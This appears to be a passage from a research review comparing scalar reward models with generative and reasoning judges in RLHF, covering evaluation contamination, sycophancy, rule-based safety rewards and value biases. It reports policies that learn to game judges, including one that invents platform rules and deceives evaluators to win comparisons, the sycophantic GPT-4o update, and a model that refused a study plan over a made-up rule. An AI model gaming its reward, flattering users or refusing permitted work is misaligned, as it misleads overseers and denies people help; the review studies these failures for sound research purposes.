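The lack of distillation can explain why reasoning judges did worse in October, but not why answer-only judges did so much better than in March. A possible reason is that the better judges in each study used the same format as the gold evaluator. The March evaluator reasoned and gave higher scores to policies trained with reasoning judges, while the October evaluator answered without reasoning and gave higher scores to policies trained with answer-only judges. Judges that resemble the gold evaluator may make similar mistakes, so a policy could exploit those mistakes without lowering its gold score.

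*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* raises a similar possibility, that the trained judges may fall back on the preferences of their original models when a policy's stories become unlike the human stories used in training. The gold evaluator and the answer-only judges could share those preferences because they started from the same model family and learned the same kind of task. The paper proposes comparing the gold evaluator with the model it was trained from, using stories from early and late in policy training.

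The weak result with the second evaluator supports this explanation, as does the fact that tricks learned from distilled judges worked on GPT-OSS-120B. But sharing a format is clearly not enough, because the judges that Liu and colleagues trained with GRPO alone also reasoned before scoring, and policies trained against them still lost gold score. The outcome seems to depend on whether the judge reaches its verdicts the way the gold evaluator does.

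The studies also measured success at different points. The October comparison used peak performance within about 460 steps, while Liu and colleagues mainly describe the results at the end of runs of up to 1,200 steps. Liu and colleagues' answer-only judges also improved the policies before the hacking began, and larger judges improved them more. The steps differ in size, so the run lengths can't be compared directly, but the October runs may have ended before a more serious exploit emerged.

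The task may also have contributed. Refusing a general instruction is sometimes right, so a judge has to take a claimed rule seriously, but refusing to write a short story is harder to defend. However, the tricks also worked on GPT-4.1 with creative writing prompts, so a judge can still be deceived when the task is to write a story.

Finally, the training algorithms differ. *R3* (2025) reports that DPO generally gave stronger and more stable results than GRPO with a generative reward model of comparable size, and attributes this to poorly calibrated scores, which matter for GRPO but not for DPO. An answer-only judge with unreliable scores could therefore do more harm under GRPO. However, Liu and colleagues also used GRPO with pairwise verdicts, which involve no scores, and their answer-only judge still led to severe hacking, so the switch from scores to comparisons cannot explain the difference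 by itself.

Weaknesses shared by the judge and the gold evaluator account for more of the results than the other explanations do. If so, the two studies mostly measure how closely each judge resembles its gold evaluator, and they provide much less evidence about which format trains policies people would prefer.

### Small scalar models against a larger judge

An answer-only judge is similar to a scalar reward model but has a different starting point and training target, so the results above may not apply to scalar models.

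Xie and colleagues also trained policies with their scalar models, which score one written criterion at a time. Each run trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with GRPO on 1,600 science questions, with four answers per question. Only the reward model changed between runs. The generative judge was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had not been trained as a judge and wrote "Yes" or "No" for each criterion. GPT-4o graded the trained policies on 100 new questions.

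| Reward model | Agreement on fixed answers | Policy score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 0.232 | 0.170 to 0.301 |
| Scalar, 0.6B | 0.79 | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
| Scalar, 1.7B | 0.84 | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
| Scalar, 4B | 0.85 | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| Scalar, 8B | 0.86 | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |
| Generative judge, 8B | 0.61 | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |

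The scalar model with 1.7 billion parameters produced the best policy. It needed 2.3 hours of judging time, while the judge needed 25.0, or 10.7 times as much. The judge has 4.7 times as many parameters, so its size probably accounts for a large part of this difference. The whole run took 8.9 hours with the scalar model and 11.2 with the judge, a much smaller difference, because the judging ran in parallel and the rest of the training took just as long with either model.

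The scores are weak evidence about the effect of format. The intervals for the scalar model's 0.643 and the judge's 0.594 overlap widely, and when the models were the same size, the judge scored higher, 0.594 to 0.506. The scalar models also had an advantage because they were trained on labels from GPT-4o, which graded the policies. The labels for 500 answers cost about $2.43, so a developer could easily have given the judge the same labels.

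The largest scalar model's weak result probably comes from how little its scores varied. In eight groups of answers from late in training, Xie and colleagues found that it gave nearly the same high reward to every answer in a group, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. Rewards from the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the generative judge varied more.

At least some of the improvement was real. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the best policy's answer to the starting policy's on 72 of 100 questions and the starting policy's on 6. They did not compare the best policy with the one trained by the generative judge.

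### Shopping searches

*SHE* (Jiao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), from Taobao's search team, compared the formats on a task with correct answers. The team trained a policy to read a search query and a product, reason in five steps, and label the match as bad, middling or good. The policy earned a reward for correct labels, and a reward model gave it extra reward for sound intermediate steps.

The measure was macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all labels equally, so rare labels count as much as common ones. It was 77.04% with GRPO alone, 77.31% with an added scalar reward model, and 77.66% with an added generative judge. A policy cannot raise this measure through output that merely sounds persuasive to an evaluator, which is a major advantage over the two larger studies.

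The difference between formats is only 0.35 points, though. With the test's 13,000 samples, a rate of 77% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Jiao and colleagues also give few details about the scalar model and its training.

### Comparisons that also change the training method

Two other experiments favour reasoning judges over scalar models, but they change more than the reward model.

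In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to reason for thousands of tokens. For each training pair, they sampled several explanations from an existing reasoning model and kept the longest one that reached the right verdict, then refined the judge with GRPO. One version rates the strength of its preference from 1 for a narrow win to 3 for a decisive one, and an answer's advantage depends on the sum of these ratings over its comparisons. Another version picks only the winner, and they divide its preference by the length of its reasoning, assuming that longer reasoning indicates a closer decision.

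Policies trained this way did better than those trained with a Bradley–Terry model built from the same preference data. But the Bradley–Terry model scored each answer separately, while the judge compared answers with each other. In the earlier experiments on ranking-based rewards, comparing answers improved the policy even when the judge stayed the same, so the advantage Hong and colleagues found may come partly from the comparisons.

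*Writing-Zero* trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on creative writing in two runs, one using a scalar reward model with GRPO and the other using a pairwise reasoning judge with a new algorithm. The new algorithm picks one story at random from each group as a temporary reference, then assigns an advantage of 1 to every story that beats it and −1 to the rest. The pairwise run's scores from an evaluation reward model rose steadily during training, and the developers report that its policy resisted reward hacking better than the scalar run's policy.

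The new algorithm could explain some of this. It ignores how large a win is, so a single extreme score cannot dominate a group as it can under GRPO. The developers also describe a familiar exploit of scalar models, in which the policy adds a long explanation of how well its answer meets the user's request. The policies that Liu and colleagues trained with reasoning judges did much the same, so this exploit is not specific to scalar models.

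### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

A fair comparison would train four types of reward model from the same base model, at the same size, on the same labelled pairs: a scalar model, an answer-only judge, a reasoning judge trained on verdicts alone, and a reasoning judge distilled from the gold evaluator. The policies would share a starting point, prompts and length of training. Online DPO would be a sensible algorithm because all four types can pick the better of two responses, so they wouldn't need separate methods for converting their outputs into rewards.

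Most importantly, the experiment would need two gold evaluators, one that reasons before answering and one that answers without reasoning, ideally from different model families than the reward models. Each would label its own set of training pairs, and both would then score every policy. If the best format changed with the evaluator, the resemblance between reward model and evaluator would explain the earlier results. If the same format won under both, the case for that format would be much stronger. People would still have to read samples from several stages of training, since a policy can learn a trick that fools both evaluators.

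This would take a lot of compute. The answer-only evaluator produces no reasoning to distil, so there would be seven combinations of reward model and evaluator, or 21 runs with three repeats each. If every run took as many GPU-hours as one of Liu and colleagues' runs with a reasoning judge, the total would be about 160,000, though the scalar and answer-only runs would take fewer.

As a first step, a reasoning evaluator from another model family could compare the stories saved from the October experiment, which would require no new training. This would show whether the answer-only judges' lead depends on using an evaluator that also answers without reasoning.

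## How can a policy be evaluated when judges also train it?

The best-known benchmarks for open-ended answers use a generative judge for scoring. If a similar judge trained the policy, the two judges' shared errors can inflate the benchmark score. Lambert and Calandra warn in *The Alignment Ceiling* that reward models and evaluations can quickly contaminate each other unless researchers hold one fixed while studying the other.

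AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares the policy's answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and outputs the probability that the policy's is better. The policy's win rate is the average of these probabilities. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder prompts selected from 200,000 that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. The judge writes its own solution first, then rates its preference between two answers on a five-point scale, once with the answers in each order. Evaluating a policy takes 1,000 judgements and costs about $20.

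Both benchmarks rank models much as Chatbot Arena's voters do, with correlations above 0.9. But those correlations come from public models that differ widely in quality, and they may not hold for a policy trained with a judge similar to the one the benchmark uses.

### Length and style control

AlpacaEval's examiner prefers long answers. When Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the baseline model to be concise, its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9%, and when they asked it for as much detail as possible, it was 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression to the examiner's verdicts:

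P(win) = σ( θ + φ · tanh( ΔL / s ) + ψ · γ )

Here θ is the policy's general advantage over the baseline, ΔL is how much longer its answer is, and s is the standard deviation of those length differences. γ is the difficulty of the instruction, and φ and ψ measure how strongly length and difficulty affect the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the last. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with ΔL set to zero. If φ is 0.8 and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, length adds 0.61 to the input of σ. An answer with no other advantage would win 65% of the time, and setting ΔL to zero brings that back to 50%.

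With length control, the concise and detailed versions scored 41.9% and 51.6%, and the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena-Hard's style control works the same way but also corrects for the density of headings, bold text and lists. Asking a Llama model for more detail raised its uncorrected Arena-Hard score from 44.5 to 53.5. After correction, the detailed version scored 39.8, slightly below the ordinary version's 41.7.

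Neither correction is complete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one policy's length-controlled score between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested length. Dubois and colleagues attacked their own method by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and leaving intact only the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributed the losses to length, and the score rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%.

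A more basic limit is that the regression corrects only for the features it includes, which leave out false claims and invented rules. Liu and colleagues found a policy that won about 90% of creative writing comparisons through deceptive answers, even after style control.

### Judges favour familiar text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers too highly. Since those answers may really be better, researchers compare the judge's ratings with other judges' ratings of the same answers. Using this kind of comparison, *UDA* (2025) found biases on Arena-Hard questions ranging from −38% to +90% across judges. *Play Favorites* (2025), which also controlled for quality, found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and almost none in older Claude models, while Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low.

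Judges can also favour other models from their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four open model families compare answers from all four, in both orders, making 9,312 judgements in total. No model judged its own answers. They measured each judge's preference for its own family as the share of comparisons the family won with that judge minus its average share with the other three. Qwen's answers won 62.0% with the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% with the others, a preference of 7.6 points. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for other families would have given 16.0 points, but about half of that reflects Qwen's better answers.

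The preference was positive in all four families and averaged 6.7 points. That average is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent entries in a top ten from AlpacaEval 2.0, so the choice of evaluation judge could easily change the order of such a list.

Familiarity seems to explain much of the effect. Judges gave each token of same-family text about twice the probability they gave to other text, and controlling for this reduced the measured preference by 61%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed style by having ten models judge sets of story constraints picked from a shared list. With authorship hidden, self-preference disappeared. With labels added, judges raised their scores for whatever carried their own name, even if the label was false. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), where every judge ranked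 its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, showing which model wrote each answer slightly weakened the preference. An examiner that never sees a policy's name can therefore still favour it for its style.

The judges that Awuni and colleagues tested also showed position bias. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, more than random noise alone could produce. The researchers counted those pairs as ties.

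### Preference leakage

A policy can acquire a judge's style through its training data. In *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of a small "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students against each other. If a student wins a share a of comparisons with its own teacher as the judge and a share b with the other student's teacher, its leakage is

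(a − b) / (a + b)

and the score for a pair of students is the average of their two values. A score of 20% could mean that each student wins 60% with its own teacher and 40% with the other. The table gives averages over Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| How the judge relates to the student's training | Leakage |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
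| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from an older or newer series wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only picked winners for DPO | 5.2% |

The DPO result is the closest to RLHF, and it suggests that learning from a judge's verdicts leaks much less than imitating its text. But DPO used a fixed set of pairs, and a policy that optimises a judge's reward for hundreds of steps has more chances to learn what the judge scores highly. Many policies also start from a model fine-tuned on another model's answers, so they may carry the larger leakage from imitation into RLHF, whichever reward model is used. Leakage isn't universal, though, and was close to zero between students of GPT-4o and Llama.

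The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it recognises an answer does not test for leakage. A small classifier, however, identified which student had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to neutralise their style cut one pair's leakage from 17.5% to 9.0%, which again suggests that style contributes to leakage.

### Does a scalar model share the examiner's errors?

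The evidence is indirect and mixed. When Dubois and colleagues introduced length control, the entries that dropped the most places were open models trained with RLHF. Three of them used PairRM, a small reward model that outputs a number, to train the policy or pick its answers. Their answers were 7% to 28% longer than the baseline's, and each fell eight places. Apparently, both the reward model and the judge scored longer answers higher.

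A scalar reward model and a generative judge probably share the biases that are common in preference data, but their other errors overlap less. When Baldo and colleagues used a generative judge to grade the counselling benchmark, the judge's scores fell while the scalar reward kept rising. If the scalar model learned from a judge's labels, however, a policy trained with it needs the same precautions as one trained directly by the judge.

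### An examiner from another family

The easiest precaution is to evaluate the policy with a different judge from the one that trained it. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen judges picked the best of eight pieces of creative writing by a GLM model, and Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the picks with Arena-Hard's reference answers. The best judge's picks won 63.2% of the time, compared with 55.6% for a judge trained only on verdicts. Claude, Qwen and GLM are separate model families, so a preference for models of the same family is unlikely to explain the difference.

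The method misses errors that all the families make. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

k / ( 1 + (k − 1) · ρ )

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ at 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel did no better than its best member, apart from a 0.2-point lead on one dataset. A test on preference pairs from RewardBench gave a similar figure of 2.0 votes.

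Asking the same judge repeatedly helps even less with errors that judges share. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges repeated their own verdicts 86% of the time and agreed with each other 76% of the time, so the choice of judge mattered more than chance variation within a single judge.

The evaluating judge's instructions affect the result, as does its model family. Mahmoud and colleagues had their three-model panel compare the medical policy trained with a strong judge against the untrained policy. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it was given rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it was not. An evaluation that used only the training rubric would have missed this reversal.

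### Human ratings on a sample

Human raters can catch errors that language models share. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four judges preferred a policy trained with reinforcement learning to its starting model on 57% to 62% of prompts. A majority of human raters preferred the trained policy on 50.7% and the starting model on 8.7%, with ties on the rest. Excluding ties, the trained policy won about 85% of the human verdicts and 83% of the judges' majority verdicts. Both groups favored the trained policy, but the judges picked a winner more often.

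Two other experiments are similarly reassuring. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) compared AI caregiver agents and found that people and the judge chose opposite winners in 24 of 400 comparisons, and that these disagreements did not change the ranking of the systems. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026) used language models as judges in both training and evaluation, and reported a strong rank correlation between their scores and human scores.

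In *DSArena* (2026), however, human and judge rankings agreed only loosely across 500 comparisons of data science agents. People chose the analysis with more tool calls 60.6% of the time, while the judges chose it 67.9% of the time. These agents had not trained against the judges. A policy trained against them could learn to make pointless tool calls, which would probably increase the disagreement.

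*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) shows that pooling several human raters' labels can make a judge look as good as a person when it isn't. Suppose three raters and a judge are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, with independent errors. Two raters agree with each other 68% of the time, but the judge agrees with the raters' majority 74% of the time, because the majority is more accurate than any one rater. A fair test would also compare an individual person with the pooled label.

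Small samples are also imprecise. A win rate near 50% from 100 comparisons has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Human raters share some of the biases at issue, including a preference for longer responses, and raters without expert knowledge can miss factual errors that are stated confidently.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Evaluators can score mathematics problems, programs with test cases and exact instructions such as word limits without a judge, so a persuasive but wrong answer gets no credit. These scores can show that a policy has become less capable while its reward rose. Li, Sun and colleagues found the least preference leakage on questions with definite answers, which suggests that judges are also safer to use on such questions.

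These tasks don't measure whether a story is good or advice is kind. One test can also miss damage that another finds, as happened with the length penalty of Lamparth and colleagues. A developer therefore needs several such tests, including some that resemble the policy's actual use.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Scores from a held-out judge are most useful when compared with the training reward. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* has the current policy answer a separate set of prompts, then grades each answer with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A consistently stricter judge would produce a steady gap between the two scores, so the warning sign is a gap that widens during training.

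A developer watching only the training reward would get no such warning. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the reward peaked within 25 steps of the last checkpoint, even in the run whose HealthBench score had peaked at step 200. In that run, choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward would have produced a worse policy than choosing by the held-out score.

This safeguard fails if the same error raises both scores, as it did for the deceptive policy of Liu and colleagues. The highest of many held-out scores is also partly due to luck, so the final result should come from a third evaluation that wasn't used to choose the checkpoint. In the *RRC* experiments, switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 for the final result addresses the luck but not any bias the two models share.

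### Reading the answers

Liu and colleagues discovered their policy's invented rules by reading about 100 of its answers. Reading can reveal an exploit that nobody has thought to measure, but it works best for common ones. A random sample of 100 answers has a 95% chance of including an exploit that appears in 3% of answers, but only a 63% chance if it appears in 1%. Readers also have to recognise the fault. A made-up platform rule is easy to spot, but it may take a doctor to notice a wrong drug dose in a fluent medical answer.

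## How does the format affect honesty, safety and diversity?

Benchmark scores leave out much of what developers mean by alignment. Developers also want a policy that corrects users who are wrong, refuses dangerous requests but not harmless ones, and doesn't assume everyone has the same tastes. Very few experiments have changed the reward model's format and then measured any of this, so arguments for either format rely largely on inference.

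### Flattery in ChatGPT

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company had recognized the problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28.

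OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical example shows how changing the weights can make the combined reward favor agreement over honest correction. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction 1 point above agreement, while the thumbs signal scores agreement 2 points above correction. With weights of 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.2 on the thumbs signal, correction scores 0.4 points higher overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, agreement scores 0.2 points higher.

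OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of training, so the April signal was probably a new use of data OpenAI already relied on in some form.

OpenAI's tests before launch mostly looked good, and users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the deployment tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the good results and later called this the wrong decision. Its user trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so much the same kind of approval was used to help train and evaluate the model.

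Neither account specifies whether any of the signals came from a scalar reward model or a generative judge, or how much weight each signal had. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, so it is easy to train a scalar model to predict these ratings, but a generative judge could learn from the same data. The episode is good evidence about the risks of using user approval as a reward, but it provides almost no evidence about the effects of the reward model's format.

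### Would a judge flatter less?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation makes a policy more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree with it. After optimisation with a KL penalty, that share changes by

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the answers that agree, m₀ is the same average over the other answers, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the policy agrees 20% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 0.2 above every correction, and β is 0.1. The optimised policy then agrees 65% of the time. If the starting policy agreed only 0.1% of the time, the same reward would raise the share to just 0.7%, so a policy that is sure of its facts has some protection.

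This result doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, so a judge that scores agreement higher will do the same damage as a scalar model that does so. Format could still matter at the extremes, because exp(r/β) grows so fast that a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh a lower average score for agreeing answers. A judge's capped rating would limit this effect, whereas a Bradley–Terry score has no cap. This is an inference from the formula that nobody appears to have tested.

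Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops sycophancy from rising, which is a penalty on answers that agree with the user's false belief. Applying the penalty requires a way to detect such agreement, and a generative judge is an obvious candidate even when the main reward model is scalar.

Human labels can lead the reward to favor agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that both people and reward models sometimes prefer sycophantic answers to truthful ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a weaker and less consistent effect in three preference datasets. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where the user deserved agreement. A reward model trained on such data has to learn when agreement is right, which is harder than learning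 to avoid it.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) comes closest to comparing formats. It tested four reward models and several language models acting as judges on pairs of answers in which one had an added bias. The judges favoured the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models' preferences also differed from people's across the biases tested, but the paper singles out the judges for sycophancy. This is evidence against the hope that judges will resist flattery because they can reason about it.

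However, the test measured preferences on fixed answers, and a policy might rarely write the kind of flattery that fooled the judges. A better experiment would train matched policies with each format and challenge their correct answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses a suitable measure, "regressive sycophancy", which is how often a model abandons a correct answer when challenged.

### Putting safety rules into the reward

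The evidence for written criteria is stronger in safety training, where developers can often state exactly what they want. Constitutional AI used written principles to label data for a scalar model. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) left out the labelling step and put the rules directly into the reward.

They broke OpenAI's example guidelines into short statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". During training, a language model reads each answer and gives the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is

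R = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where R_helpful is the score of an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness, the φs are mainly those probabilities, and the ws are weights. Some of the φs combine several statements into a class such as "ideal refusal". The method is a hybrid, in which an answer-only judge corrects the score of a conventional reward model.

To set the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four answers to each safety prompt, for example a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with forbidden content. They then chose weights so that the total reward ranked the answers correctly. With about 20 weights to fit, this takes a few minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 answers, which the team used to refine the judge's instructions.

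The table shows how team members, who could not see which model had written which answer, rated the trained policies.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Added human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Added rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The policy trained on human safety data was the safest, but it refused about one harmless request in seven. The policy trained with rules made almost none of these refusals and was only slightly less safe. Its F1 score was just 1.3 points higher than that of the policy trained only for helpfulness, and the two scores had standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so this test does not establish that it is better. The gap was much wider on unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, where the policy trained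 with rules avoided unsafe content 96% of the time and the one trained only for helpfulness 69%, though these figures come from the same kind of judge.

The comparison changes both the source of the labels and how they enter the reward. In a cleaner test, adding the rules to the reward model trained on human safety data cut unnecessary refusals by about 16 percentage points.

Labels can leave out information that the reward model needs. The first policy trained with human safety data refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Annotators had followed their instructions, but only a third of the harmless prompts came with a refusal marked as a bad answer, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Safety data made up just 1% of its training set. Mu and colleagues had to add bad refusals by hand before they could use the human data as a baseline.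 A rule against refusing harmless requests would have penalised each of these refusals as it appeared.

### From rules to reasoning

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) also teaches the rules to the policy. A model first answers safety prompts with the relevant rules provided, and a reward model that is also given the rules filters out poor answers. The policy then learns to reproduce the reasoning and answers without seeing the rules. In the reinforcement learning stage, the same reward model scores the policy's new answers against the rules.

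OpenAI used this method for o1, its first series of reasoning models. The o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1 avoided unsafe output on 92% of a difficult set of requests, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. o1 also answered 94% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, compared with 92% for GPT-4o. On requests with images, o1 complied with 96% of the harmless ones and GPT-4o with 48%, but o1 was slightly less safe. The two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the method, let alone the effect of the reward model's format.

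OpenAI's next method came with a controlled test. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, stopped rewarding the policy for deciding correctly whether to refuse. The reward became

r = h · s

where h is how helpful the answer is and s how well it follows the safety rules, both between 0 and 1. A fully detailed answer to a dangerous question might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a general overview with safe alternatives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Multiplication means that no amount of helpfulness can make up for a serious violation. In the sum that Mu and colleagues used, a high enough helpfulness score could in principle outweigh the penalty.

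Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with the new approach and one with refusal training. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's rules, rated 90% of the new model's answers safe and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other's in 30%. OpenAI then used the new approach in GPT-5. The paper describes what its reward models score but not whether they give their judgments as numbers or text, so the gain shows the value of rewarding the right thing, not the effect of the format.

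### Changing the rules without new labels

The strongest practical argument for a judge is that developers can edit its instructions. OpenAI, for example, revised its rules on illicit behaviour for safe-completion training. The old rules depended on whether the user was asking for advice on wrongdoing, and the new ones depend on whether the answer would meaningfully help someone do it. Human labels made under the old rules would favour refusing many requests that the new rules allow in part.

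In a similar test, Mu and colleagues took a reward model trained on outdated safety data, which led to many unnecessary refusals, and added the current rules as a correction. Refusals of harmless requests fell by about 10 percentage points and safety improved. Adding new rules still requires testing the judge's instructions on labelled examples and then retraining the policy, but this is much faster than collecting preferences again.

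The judge also has to apply the rules accurately. In the same experiments, the largest judge assessed 94% of the statements correctly, the next largest 75% and the smallest 44%. Policies trained with smaller judges refused more harmless requests. The largest judge was comparable in size to GPT-4. Small models have improved a lot since then, but developers still need to check each new rule against examples.

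A judge that understands its instructions may still not follow them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* found judges applying a forbidden rule, and Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold evaluator's instructions but it still accepted invented platform rules. Short statements such as "the response contains an apology" leave less room for persuasion than a general question about whether a refusal was justified. But they only work where people can break good behaviour into such statements, which Mu and colleagues acknowledge is difficult for something like an essay.

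### Can anyone audit the reasons?

A reasoning judge writes an explanation that a person can read, which should make the reward easier to audit. This works only if the explanation supports the verdict and is what led the judge to it.

The comparisons with human critiques and the *R-Align* experiments showed that many explanations fail the first requirement. The written explanations were still useful because they let an auditor find flawed reasons that the verdicts alone would not reveal.

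Evidence on the second requirement is mixed. Reasoning clearly affects verdicts, because Wu and colleagues found that turning it on changed hundreds of verdicts on one benchmark, some for the better and some for the worse. But the stated reasoning does not always determine the verdict. Zhou's judge was told to recalculate each solution, yet it accepted far more wrong answers than it could have if it had done so. A more direct test would be to edit the explanation, for instance by removing its mention of a factual error, and check whether the judge's verdict changes.

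The same doubt applies to policies that reason. OpenAI calls it an open research question whether a model's written reasoning accurately reflects its thinking, but the text can still be informative. A monitor flagged 0.17% of about 102,000 of these chains of reasoning as deceptive, and in half of the flagged cases the model had made up a rule. In one, the model refused to help with a university study plan because it decided that helping would be cheating. Such refusals are rare, but a judge that accepts made-up rules would reward them.

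Reasoning judges are also hard to audit because they write so much during training that people can read only a tiny sample and must leave the rest to another model. Rule-based rewards may be easier to audit, even though their judge gives no reasons, because the total is a weighted sum and a developer can see exactly how many points an answer lost for criticising the user. The developer still can't see why the judge decided that the answer criticised the user, or how the ordinary reward model arrived at its part of the total.

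### Values from the base model

Reward models also have biases that don't come from their preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten scalar reward models by having them score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma tended to give relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while models built on Meta's Llama did so for words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom". This difference appeared even between two models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data.

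To find the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both Llama and Gemma bases on identical data. The gap narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through 77,000 preference pairs. Removing most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and that many did not close the gap with models built on Qwen. The same leanings appeared in the base models' word probabilities before any reward training. One-word answers are a narrow test, but they let researchers check every possible answer instead of a sample.

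Generative judges may inherit even more of their base model's values. Two GRM models, which keep their text output layer, still showed a striking gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs, though Christian and colleagues caution that this comparison does not isolate the cause. A judge that works from instructions alone has had no preference training to dilute those values. But developers can instruct a judge in writing to give weight to both freedom and love, which they cannot do with an ordinary scalar model, although whether the judge would follow the instruction is untested.

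### What happens to the minority

Policy optimisation can also remove most of the disagreement among people from the model's outputs, even when the reward model represents it accurately. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer story A and 40% prefer story B. The Bradley–Terry model fits this with a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the starting policy writes both stories equally often and β is 0.1, the optimised policy writes A 98% of the time.

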